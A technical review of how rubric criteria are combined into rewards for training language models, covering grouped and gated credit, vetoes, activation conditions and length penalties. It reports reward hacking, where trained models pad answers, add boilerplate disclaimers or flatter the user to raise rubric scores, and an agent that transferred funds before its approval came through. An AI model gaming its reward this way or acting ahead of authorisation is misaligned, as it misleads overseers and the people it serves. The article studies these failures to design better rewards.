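| Original criteria, grouped verbatim | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, graded credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

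Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that additive training had lost, or about a third. ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria and adds failure clauses, recovered 10.8 points. At the 8B model size, ProRubric scored 45.8 and addition scored 29.5. Grouping without rewording achieved 11.4 points of that 16.3-point gain.

However, strict all-or-nothing groups weren't necessary. Four levels of credit per group did about as well as two, given that results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. So did a single holistic score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist, which reached 47.6 at 8B, slightly ahead of ProRubric. No criterion earns points by itself under any of these rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding up separate criteria, but it doesn't show that a hard gate is the best replacement, and it didn't test a core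 criterion that must be met before secondary criteria earn points.

Changing the aggregation also changed the judge's task. The judge gave one verdict for each group, under an instruction that everything in it must hold, instead of giving the usual 30 verdicts for a program to multiply within each group. A judge might read an answer more strictly, or more as a whole, when it has to decide on several requirements at once. Multiplying the separate verdicts in code would show how much of the improvement comes from the arithmetic.

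Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% and hardly changed appropriateness, so length doesn't explain why ProRubric beat addition. ProRubric's answers were also longer than the shortened ones. With answers regenerated under a common limit of 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the additive model's in 83% of decided pairs. Length may still explain part of the drop from the untrained model, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

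The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and made criteria that call for needless tests negative. This did not improve appropriateness, but the new weights fall far short of the condition in the previous section. In a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, four critical criteria would rise to 3 points each. The condition requires each of them to be worth more than the other positive criteria combined, which is about 20 points. Giving the critical criteria much more weight might work better.

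### Where the remedy falls short

In medicine, every model in the study trained with a rubric reward scored lower for appropriateness than the untrained model. ProRubric scored highest, at 53.6, with a strong KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. But its coverage was then only 28.4, so the model had learned little. With a milder penalty, ProRubric reached a more useful compromise of 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while addition scored 27.9 and 27.7.

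Ordinary fine-tuning did better in medicine than training with any of these rewards. The study trained the 4B model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, and the model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing good answers with an additive rubric evidently needn't do harm, and the harm starts when a model can search for new ways to score. But at 8B, fine-tuning lowered the score on the science test GPQA-Diamond by 12.0 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.1.

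Outside medicine, the study used four general criteria for appropriateness, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and leaves out needless material. Additive training lowered the appropriateness score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better in all four domains, with changes of −15.6, −3.7, −0.3 and +24.3. There is no firm explanation for the improvement in writing, but one possibility given in the study is that a model trained on writing works new material into the text instead of appending it.

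In science, grouping alone helped little. Grouping the criteria verbatim, scoring holistically and rewriting the criteria one-to-one each improved on addition by at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science rubrics in this dataset have only about seven or eight criteria, many of which require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. Grouping therefore has fewer easy points to remove. Rewriting and grouping the criteria together seems to have helped more than doing either separately.

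The two judges gave opposite results on whether the science answers got worse. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the additive model's answers over the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 90% of decided pairs. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to weight completeness differently.

ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions that call for a survey of the scientific literature, gives credit for covering many findings. Training on added points did slightly better there than ProRubric, scoring 62.9 against 61.1 for the 4B model and 65.8 against 64.9 for the 8B model, because ProRubric's answers sometimes left out niche cases. Across seven benchmarks from all four domains, the 4B model still averaged 1.3 points higher with ProRubric.

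### Do rubrics leave out what can go wrong?

Four months earlier, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had reported the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and explained it differently. In their view, rubrics list what a good answer should contain but omit most of the ways an answer can be bad. A model can then satisfy the rubric while getting worse in ways that don't lower its score.

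One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, using group-relative training and a weighted sum. Some runs used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results. This separated cases where the judge misapplied the rubric from cases where the rubric rewarded the wrong answers even when a good judge applied it.

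To study the rubric, they used the medical run with the stronger judge and had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric in front of them, the panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
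| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings may have widened the gap. Judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That preference is reasonable in medicine, but it was likely to lower the trained model's scores.

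Mahmoud and colleagues then had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of the first kind by weight, up from 27.6% before training, but slightly fewer of the second kind than before. The largest gain was on criteria that call for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can satisfy these by adding a standard sentence about seeing a doctor.

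The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. But the proportion of false claims didn't rise when the model satisfied more of a prompt's content criteria (the correlation was −0.01). The extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims, which fits a rubric that adds points for each claim and seldom deducts them.

The evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and each setup had a single training run. They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where criteria that check for errors or forbid something carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, which they regard as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. However, the model they tested had still been trained on the RubricHub rubrics, and the judges saw no rubric, so the smaller drop must come from the different questions.

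### Which evidence separates the two explanations?

All the training runs in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment used a weighted sum, so they can't show whether another rule would have avoided the problem. Changing the rule while keeping the criteria can, and so can adding a criterion while keeping the sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did both. The added criterion asked the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. These are the resulting appropriateness scores for the 4B medical model, which scored 54.1 before training:

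| Training reward | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Under addition, filling the gap in the rubric gained 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria verbatim. ProRubric and the added criterion together gained 17.1 points, close to the sum of their separate effects (19.0). This suggests two largely separate problems, so neither explanation is enough on its own. Even with both changes, the model finished 11 points below its starting score.

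The added criterion has an unfair advantage because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria that measure appropriateness. ProRubric isn't a pure test of the combining rule either, since its failure clauses introduce new requirements. Verbatim grouping is the best evidence that addition is part of the problem, because it adds nothing new about what to avoid and still helped at both model sizes. The needless test is some evidence against this. Verbatim grouping took off only 1.4 points for it, whereas addition took off 4.6 once the rubric included the added criterion. A gate can't enforce a requirement that isn't in the rubric. However, the holistic score took off 4.5 points with the original criteria, perhaps because a judge giving one overall rating can mark an answer down for something that no criterion covers.

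Better criteria can also improve training without any change to the sum. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes bad answers that still satisfy every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch them. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which the original rubric doesn't check. The final reward is the fraction of criteria met. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings, but the competing methods also differed in how they wrote the rubric, so this doesn't show how much compensation remained.

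*From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested the effect of aggregation on evaluation, where a model can't adapt its answers to the scoring rule. It kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, varied the weighting, and compared a flat list with a hierarchy. Neither change gave consistent improvements, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. This result may not carry over to training, because the damage in the medical training runs came from the model adapting its answers to the scoring rule.

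The training judge may be a third cause. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits at the start and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar divergence in *Rubric Dropout* when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%.

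They attribute the decline to using the same rubric at every step, which gives the model time to perfect a shortcut. Their remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time and adds up the rest. Leaving out about half raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than ordinary addition.

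Grouping could make the judge err more often. In a third of the wrongly awarded credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the criterion had two or more requirements and the answer met only some of them. A ProRubric group is this kind of criterion, with one requirement per member. Asking the judge about each requirement separately and combining the verdicts in code would avoid that mistake, but then a single wrong "no" would deny the answer credit for the whole group.

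## How is conditional credit written into a rubric?

Designers often want a narrower condition than ProRubric's groups impose, such as making only the style points depend on correctness. The several ways to write one differ in how many points a failure removes and in whether the scoring code or the judge enforces the condition.

### Multiplying by a mask

The simplest method is the veto, which multiplies the ordinary weighted score by a 0/1 mask:

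```
score = points_earned / points_available
if any core criterion failed:
    score = 0
```

*Bank-World* scores its 50 banking tasks this way. In the single-turn tasks, where the agent gets one assignment and no further messages, two criteria are mandatory: reaching the right main decision and completing the required actions. Together they carry 50% to 60% of the weight. In the multi-turn tasks, the agent works with a simulated employee, and the mask covers two kinds of evidence:

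$$r = G\left(\tfrac{1}{2}D + \tfrac{1}{2}Q\right)$$

Here $D$ is the share of program checks passed, $Q$ is the weighted share of rubric criteria met, and $G$ is 1 only if the agent meets every mandatory requirement.

A mandatory requirement can cover the order of events as well as the final result. In one attempt, a Gemini agent had approval to transfer $43,650, found evidence for a larger amount and requested approval for $51,800. It transferred the larger amount while the request was pending. The simulated manager approved the request three minutes later, but the attempt scored zero because approval had to come before the transfer.

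The single-turn code uses the equivalent penalty instead of a mask, where $m$ is the number of mandatory criteria that failed:

$$r = \max(0,\; Q - m)$$

A smaller penalty would let some attempts keep points despite failing a mandatory criterion. The lightest mandatory criterion in these tasks carries 0.14 of the weight, so an attempt that fails only that criterion has a $Q$ of 0.86. A penalty of 0.5 would leave it with 0.36. The penalty form is useful in scoring software that can add and subtract but can't multiply one criterion by another.

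The veto left very little partial credit. Of the 800 single-turn attempts, 399 scored zero, 339 earned full marks and 62 fell in between. The secondary criteria carry 40% to 50% of the weight but lowered the score of only those 62 attempts. Of the attempts that scored zero, 173 reached the right decision but didn't complete the required actions. They scored the same as the 212 attempts that failed both mandatory criteria. Conditional credit would have given each of the 173 at least 0.35 for the decision.

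A mask also makes a badly written core criterion more harmful, because a criterion that no output can meet sets every score to zero. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues instruct the model that writes their rubrics to check that the reference answer satisfies every essential criterion, and to treat any criterion the answer doesn't satisfy as wrong or unnecessary.

### Running checks in sequence

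A scorer can also run its checks in order and stop at the first failure. OpenEnv's *Rubrics* is a tutorial for a framework that supplies environments for reinforcement learning, and it covers three components that designers can combine:

- WeightedSum adds up several scores, with weights that sum to 1.
- Gate returns zero if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns that score unchanged.
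- Sequential runs its steps in order and returns zero as soon as one of them does, without running the rest.

The tutorial combines them to score code written by a model. Written out as plain steps, its example is:

```
if the code does not compile:        return 0
if fewer than half the tests pass:   return 0
return 0.7 * share_of_tests_passed + 0.3 * style
```

The last line assumes that Sequential returns the score of its final step when no step scores zero, which the tutorial implies but doesn't state. If Sequential multiplied the step scores instead, it would count the tests twice, and code that passes 60% of them with perfect style would score 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.43.

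If Sequential does return the final step's score, that code gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72, which is more than the 0.70 for code that passes every test but gets nothing for style. The gate prevents style from making up for failed tests only below the threshold of 0.5, because above it the score is an ordinary sum.

The lowest score the tutorial's style check gives is too high to produce this exact reversal. The check gives 1.0 to code without consecutive blank lines and 0.6 to any other code, so code that passes every test scores at least 0.88. But code that passes 90% of the tests with clean style scores 0.93, which is still higher than the 0.88 for code that passes every test but fails the style check.

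Raising the threshold doesn't solve this unless it goes all the way to 1. If $t$ is the share of tests passed and $\sigma$ is the style score of the fully working code, faulty code with perfect style wins whenever

$$0.7\,(1-t) < 0.3\,(1-\sigma)$$

This is easier to satisfy when the faulty code fails fewer tests. With the tutorial's style check, a reversal can occur when the faulty code fails only one test, provided the suite has at least six. In a suite of ten, for example, the weight condition is met because each test is worth 0.07 and style can change the score by 0.12.

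The gate's placement also matters. The tutorial's complete environment keeps the compilation gate but drops the one on tests, so code that compiles and fails every test still gets 0.3 for clean style. Another example puts the compilation gate inside a weighted sum, with weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. Code that doesn't compile loses the 0.2 and whatever the tests would have earned, but it keeps the style points because a gate inside a sum controls only its own term.

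OpenEnv recommends stopping early when the later steps run slow tests or call a language model, because doing so saves money. However, stopping early leaves no data on how the failed output would have done on the skipped checks. OpenEnv also stores each component's most recent score, so a skipped component may still show its score from an earlier output.

### Gating only the secondary points

The code example could instead gate only the style points:

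```
score = 0.7 * share_of_tests_passed
if every test passes:
    score = score + 0.3 * style
```

All three versions in this table require the code to compile:

| Tests passed | Style | Everything gated at 50% | Everything gated at 100% | Style gated at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
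| 100% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A rubric that withholds all credit unless the code passes every test ranks working code first but gives all faulty code the same score. Withholding only the style points also ranks working code first, and it still ranks faulty code by how many tests it passes.

A secondary criterion can depend on several core criteria, or on another secondary criterion. Lv and colleagues handle this with a graph that links each criterion to its conditions. They build it once for each prompt, before scoring, and use it for every output. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

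$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product runs over the conditions $j$ of criterion $i$. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is by default 0.2 for a strong prerequisite and 0.6 for a weak one. If a criterion has two strong prerequisites and both definitely fail, it keeps 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of its credit.

In a chain of soft gates, a later criterion can keep more credit than an earlier one when the first prerequisite fails. For example, credit for using evidence might depend on the facts being true, and credit for the conclusion on the use of evidence, both as strong prerequisites. If the facts are false and the judge accepts everything else, the evidence criterion keeps 20% of its credit, while the conclusion keeps 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, although it rests on the same false facts. Making the conclusion also depend directly on the facts lowers its share to about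 7%. With hard gates, both criteria would get no credit, with or without that direct link.

### A veto for a named error

So far, each gate has stayed shut until the output meets a core criterion. A gate can also stay open until the judge finds a particular error. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. Their training set has 50,248 examples, with about seven criteria each on average. The reward adds credit for the final answer to credit for the rubric:

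$$R = v\,\big(\alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{rub}}\big)$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the weighted share of positive criteria met. The published equation omits $v$, but the paper's text describes it. The value of $v$ is 0 if the judge confirms that the response contains any of the listed pitfalls, such as a common mistake or a mention of an object that isn't in the image, and 1 otherwise.

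With $\alpha$ at 0.5, as in training, a right answer that meets none of the positive criteria scores 0.5. A wrong answer that met all of them would also score 0.5, but it is likely to miss some because the criteria often state the correct content. The veto applies whether or not the final answer is right, so a response with the right answer scores zero if it commits one pitfall, while a response with a wrong answer keeps its rubric points if it commits none of the listed pitfalls.

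The labels and weights in this rubric are a poor guide to how each criterion affects the score. The instructions to the model that writes the rubrics say that violating an essential criterion makes a response useless, but the response loses only that criterion's weight, which is at most 5 points. A response that commits a pitfall loses all credit, even though the pitfall's weight is only −1 or −2. Gunjal and colleagues also tell their rubric writer that omitting an essential item invalidates the response, but they score essential items as part of an ordinary weighted sum. Neither definition affects the score unless the formula includes a gate to enforce it.

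Tian and colleagues retry a failed call to the judge up to three times. After that, they count a missing verdict on the final answer as zero but don't count a missing verdict on a pitfall as a violation. A technical fault can therefore reduce a response's credit but can't trigger the veto. They report a benchmark result of 66.25 after training on the final answer alone and 67.74 with the combined reward. The combined reward adds partial credit as well as the veto, and the runs used different batch sizes, so the gain can't be attributed to the veto.

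*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes a veto among several ways of combining scores and describes it in words: failing a critical criterion can cancel the reward from all the others. The main example targets reward hacking, where a model earns points without improving its answers. The researchers looked through early training runs for unusually high rewards, identified the tricks behind them and wrote a rubric against those tricks for later stages. The rubric gives a zero to any response that praises the user's question in its opening sentence or praises itself anywhere. A response that opens with "This is a great question" gets a zero, but calling artificial intelligence an interesting field is not penalized.

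This veto can cancel the credit for a correct answer because of its style, which is the reverse of giving credit for style only when the answer is correct. It is easier to justify for the creative and emotional tasks it was built for, where responses had been earning points through flattery and can easily leave it out. Huang and colleagues say the rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and made longer training possible. Li and colleagues also add the special criteria in their veto to counter reward hacking. Without these criteria, the reward is the ordinary rubric score.

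A list of named errors can't replace a core criterion. If the purchasing manager's rubric had a veto for naming the wrong supplier, the veto would miss an answer that named neither supplier, or one with an unlisted error. A gate that requires the right supplier blocks both.

### Putting the condition into the wording

A designer can leave the scoring code alone and write the condition into each secondary criterion. In the purchasing manager's rubric, "The answer is under a hundred words" becomes "The answer names the right supplier, gives the right price difference and is under a hundred words". If the judge applies this correctly, the new verdict is

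$$s_i' = g\, s_i$$

where $g$ is 1 only if both core criteria are met. An ordinary weighted sum of the new verdicts then equals conditional credit. The tidy answer with the wrong price difference fails all four reworded criteria and scores 0.3, as it did with a gate in the formula.

Writing the condition into each secondary criterion works with any software that can add up points, but the judge then has to enforce the condition. With four secondary criteria, it decides whether the price difference is right five times, once for the core criterion and once for each secondary one, and its verdicts may disagree. An answer could lose the core points for a wrong figure and still get points for brevity. A gate in the code avoids this by using one verdict throughout. Rewording the criteria also means that the correct figure has to appear in all five, so a correction to the reference answer takes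 five edits.

### Hard rules and principles

Some rubrics label criteria by how binding they are and let the judge apply the priority. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model divides criteria into hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which are broader qualities. A judge model then uses the rubric to pick the better of two answers. It gives a preference and no score, so there are no points to make conditional.

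In one *OpenRubrics* example, the prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judge models choose a longer, more detailed answer that breaks the limit. The *OpenRubrics* judge rejects that answer for breaking a hard rule and chooses the one-paragraph answer. The judge learned to do this in training, and no scoring code guarantees that it will put hard rules first every time. The paper's benchmark comparison with other judges doesn't isolate the effect of putting hard rules first.

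The instructions in *CDRRM* (2026) make the order explicit, with principles used only when the hard rules can't fully separate two answers:

```
compare the answers on the hard rules
if the hard rules do not decide:
    compare them on the principles
```

This works better than a veto when both answers break the same hard rule. A veto would give both zero, but here the grader can still use the principles to choose between them.

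However, a hard rule in this sense may not be a core criterion. Liu and colleagues list factuality among the principles. If the purchasing manager had asked for fewer than a hundred words, the word limit would be a hard rule and factual accuracy could be a principle. A short wrong answer would then beat a correct one of 110 words. *CDRRM* also requires hard rules to be objectively verifiable, which again favours easily checked criteria such as length.

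*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) defines a hard rule as an explicit requirement whose violation makes the response unacceptable, which is closer to a core criterion. It defines a principle as a quality that a response can have to a greater or lesser degree. A criterion's type doesn't depend on how the judge checks it, so a requirement that takes careful reading to verify can still be a hard rule.

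### Prerequisites and activation conditions

Before adding a gate, a designer has to decide what it means for the condition to fail. Lv and colleagues distinguish prerequisites from activation conditions. A prerequisite is something the output needs before it deserves the credit. For example, its facts must be true before it earns credit for using evidence. An activation condition determines whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

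Failing a prerequisite is a fault, so the output should lose the dependent points. An inactive criterion isn't a fault, and the output should neither gain nor lose by it. This means that the two conditions belong in different parts of the formula. With $g_i$ for the prerequisite gate on criterion $i$, $a_i$ for whether the criterion applies (1 or 0) and positive weights,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, g_i\, w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i a_i\, w_i}$$

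The prerequisite gate appears only in the numerator, so points lost to a failed prerequisite still count toward the total available. The activation term appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a criterion that doesn't apply has no effect on the score.

Suppose the purchasing manager's rubric gains a 2-point secondary criterion that says an answer must state the exchange rate if it converts currencies. Both suppliers bill in pounds, so no conversion is needed. If the criterion stays in the denominator and the judge marks it as failed, a perfect answer scores 10/12, or 0.83. If the judge marks it as met because there was nothing to state, the perfect answer scores 1, but under additive scoring an answer that meets none of the other criteria scores 2/12, or 0.17. Removing the criterion from both the points earned and the points available gives the perfect answer 1 and the other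 answer 0.

*Bank-World* removes criteria that depend on a message the agent never received. In one task, the simulated employee may ask whether the bank holds the title to a particular truck, and the agent should explain that the bank doesn't. A test run with both the question and the reply deleted still earned full credit. If none of the requirements in one half of a multi-turn score apply, that half counts as 1, which avoids dividing by zero.

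Lv and colleagues always divide by the sum of all the positive weights. This causes no problem in their caveat example, because the criterion is a penalty and its negative weight isn't part of that sum. But if a positive criterion applied only to answers that give medical advice, its weight would still count in the sum for every answer, so an answer that rightly gave no medical advice could never reach the full score.

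Removing criteria that don't apply is safest when the prompt alone determines which ones apply. Otherwise, an answer can raise its score by making another criterion apply. The correct but untidy answer to the purchasing manager scores 6/10, or 0.6, but it would score 8/12, or 0.67, if it added a needless currency conversion and stated the rate. Conditional credit doesn't prevent this, because the answer meets both core criteria. Writing the criterion as a penalty prevents it. An answer that converts currencies without giving the rate loses 2 points, one that gives the rate loses nothing, and the denominator stays at 10 for every answer.

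An agent's questions can also affect which requirements apply. In one multi-turn *Bank-World* task, Grok 4.7 received a confirmation in all eight attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in five, GPT-6.1 Sol in one and Gemini 4 Argon in none. A requirement triggered by that message would apply to every Grok attempt and no Gemini attempt. If a good agent should have asked for the confirmation, the rubric needs a separate criterion for asking that applies to every attempt.

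## Should speed and brevity count only when the answer is right?

Length and running time are the easiest secondary criteria to score, because a program can measure them without a judge. Brevity is also the easiest to satisfy, since a model can always stop writing. Suppose a model solving mathematics problems earns 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 times the fraction of the length limit it leaves unused. A nearly empty wrong answer earns about 0.5, while full-length answers that are right 40% of the time earn 0.4 on average, so training pushes the model toward writing almost nothing.

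These weights satisfy the weight condition, because correctness is worth 1 point and brevity at most 0.5. That condition guarantees the right order on a single problem, but not in the averages.

Group-relative training adds another problem, because lowering the weight on brevity has no effect when every sampled answer is wrong, as happens on problems the model can't yet solve. Suppose full brevity is worth 0.5 points and four wrong answers use 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the limit. Their rewards are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and after division by the standard deviation the shortest gets an advantage of 1.34. It would get the same advantage if full brevity were worth 0.01 points, because the weight multiplies both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels out.

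Leaving length out of the reward also has a drawback, because answers can become much longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B for chat without a length term, and its average answer on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. They attribute the growth to the reward model, which tends to give higher scores to longer answers.

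### Four ways to treat wrong answers differently

One option is to penalise length only in correct answers. Arora and Zanette proposed such a rule in 2025, which Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, restate as

$$R = y\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - m}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the answer's length, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and every wrong answer scores 0.

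Li and colleagues multiply the task reward $q$, which lies between 0 and 1, by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to the group's average $\bar{\ell}$. They call the method GR3:

$$R = q \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

For mathematics, $\alpha$ is set to 0.33, so a correct answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. This is another penalty on correct answers alone if $q$ can only be 0 or 1, but it works as a soft gate if $q$ is graded.

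Instead of a penalty, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use a bonus of $w$ points for staying within 4,000 tokens, which an answer earns only if it is also correct:

$$R = y + w\,y\,\mathbf{1}[\ell \le 4000]$$

The last rule is asymmetric, in that wrong answers can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, first compute how far an answer's length is from the group's mean, in standard deviations, and call this $z$. They then set $b = \tanh(-0.5z)$, which is positive for short answers, negative for long ones and always between −1 and 1. The reward is

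$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.3\,b & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.1 + 0.3\,\min(0, b) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The table applies each rule to four answers to one problem, with a length limit of 8,000 tokens, $\alpha = 0.2$ for the correct-only penalty and $w = 1$ for the bonus:

| Rule | Right, 2,000 tokens | Right, 6,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 7,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
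| Additive brevity points | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Correct-only penalty | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative rescaling | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional bonus | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric rule | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

All five rules rank both right answers first, but they differ in how they score the wrong ones. The correct-only penalty, the rescaling and the conditional bonus give the two wrong answers the same score. Under these three rules, a group with no right answer doesn't push the model toward shorter answers, but the model also learns nothing from it.

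The asymmetric rule keeps some of that pressure. Group-relative training responds only to differences between rewards, so avoiding a penalty has the same effect as earning a bonus. If four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, the two shortest each get an advantage of 0.84 and the longest gets −1.61. Shortening an answer that is already below the average length earns nothing more, but the average falls as the long answers disappear. A designer might still want this rule to discourage long, failed attempts, but it may also discourage long attempts that would eventually succeed.

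Jiang and colleagues use their rule in the second of two training phases. The first phase rewards correct answers in which the model's uncertainty about the next token repeatedly drops. With only the second phase, which targets length, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% on five benchmarks, about the same as before training (63.0%) and slightly less than after training on correctness alone (64.2%). Its answers were a fifth shorter than before training. Using both phases in sequence gave an average of 66.1% across four runs and 68.4% in the best run. These comparisons vary the phases, not the treatment of wrong answers, so they don't show what the asymmetry contributes.

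There is some evidence against rules of this kind. Li and colleagues also tried the length reward from Kimi k1.5, another language model, and training collapsed. They blame additive shaping without a gate. But in their formula for the Kimi reward, wrong answers already can't gain from being short, so blocking those gains may not be enough to prevent collapse.

### Adding or multiplying

Li and colleagues compared additive and multiplicative length terms directly. With an additive term, answers shortened quickly and the task reward fell at every weight they tried. With the multiplicative term, the task reward kept rising. They present this comparison as training curves, and their benchmark results mostly compare GR3 with training that has no length term:

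| Benchmark and model | Correctness or quality reward only | GR3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, 7B | 57.1% (11,079 tokens) | 60.1% (7,923 tokens) |
| MATH500, 7B | 92.1% (5,006 tokens) | 94.0% (1,764 tokens) |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B | 42.4 (10,956 tokens) | 41.6 (7,504 tokens) |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, 8B | 90.6 (2,343 tokens) | 92.8 (1,178 tokens) |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, MATH500 has easier problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming and Arena-Hard-Auto tests chat. The results show that a model can become much more concise with little or no loss of accuracy. They don't show how much of this improvement comes from multiplying, because GR3 also measures length against the group's average and sets $\alpha$ so that a typical good answer keeps a positive advantage.

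When the task reward is graded, multiplying it by the length term still lets brevity make up for lower quality. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, an answer of quality 0.8 and average length scores 0.60, the same as an answer of quality 0.7 and half that length. Li and colleagues use a much smaller $\alpha$ of 0.00133 for chat. An answer twice the average length then scores only about 0.1% lower than an equally good one of average length, so length changes the ranking only when answers are nearly equal in quality.

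The task reward also has to be non-negative. If two equally bad answers each had a raw score of −2, multiplying by the longer answer's smaller length factor would bring its score closer to zero, so the longer answer would score higher. Li and colleagues avoid this by converting the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1.

They also tested hard gates in chat, applying the length penalty only to answers whose quality exceeded a threshold. Every threshold gave lower quality than training without a length term, and answers became shorter than the original model's. They attribute this to the sudden change at the threshold. The direction of the change probably matters too, because crossing the threshold turned on a penalty, so an answer just above it could score less than a slightly worse one just below. A gate that adds a bonus doesn't have this problem, so the experiment is weak evidence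 about hard gates in general.

### Why a smaller weight is a poor substitute for a condition

Giving brevity less weight seems simpler than rewarding it only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues tested both when training DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and $w$ points for staying within 4,000 tokens, with $w$ set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In half the runs, it earned the length points only if its answer was also correct.

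The GDPO paper tests each version with both ordinary GRPO and its own method, GDPO. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total, which can hide how many rewards an answer earned. For example, with two answers and two rewards, if one answer earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the other answer gets 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

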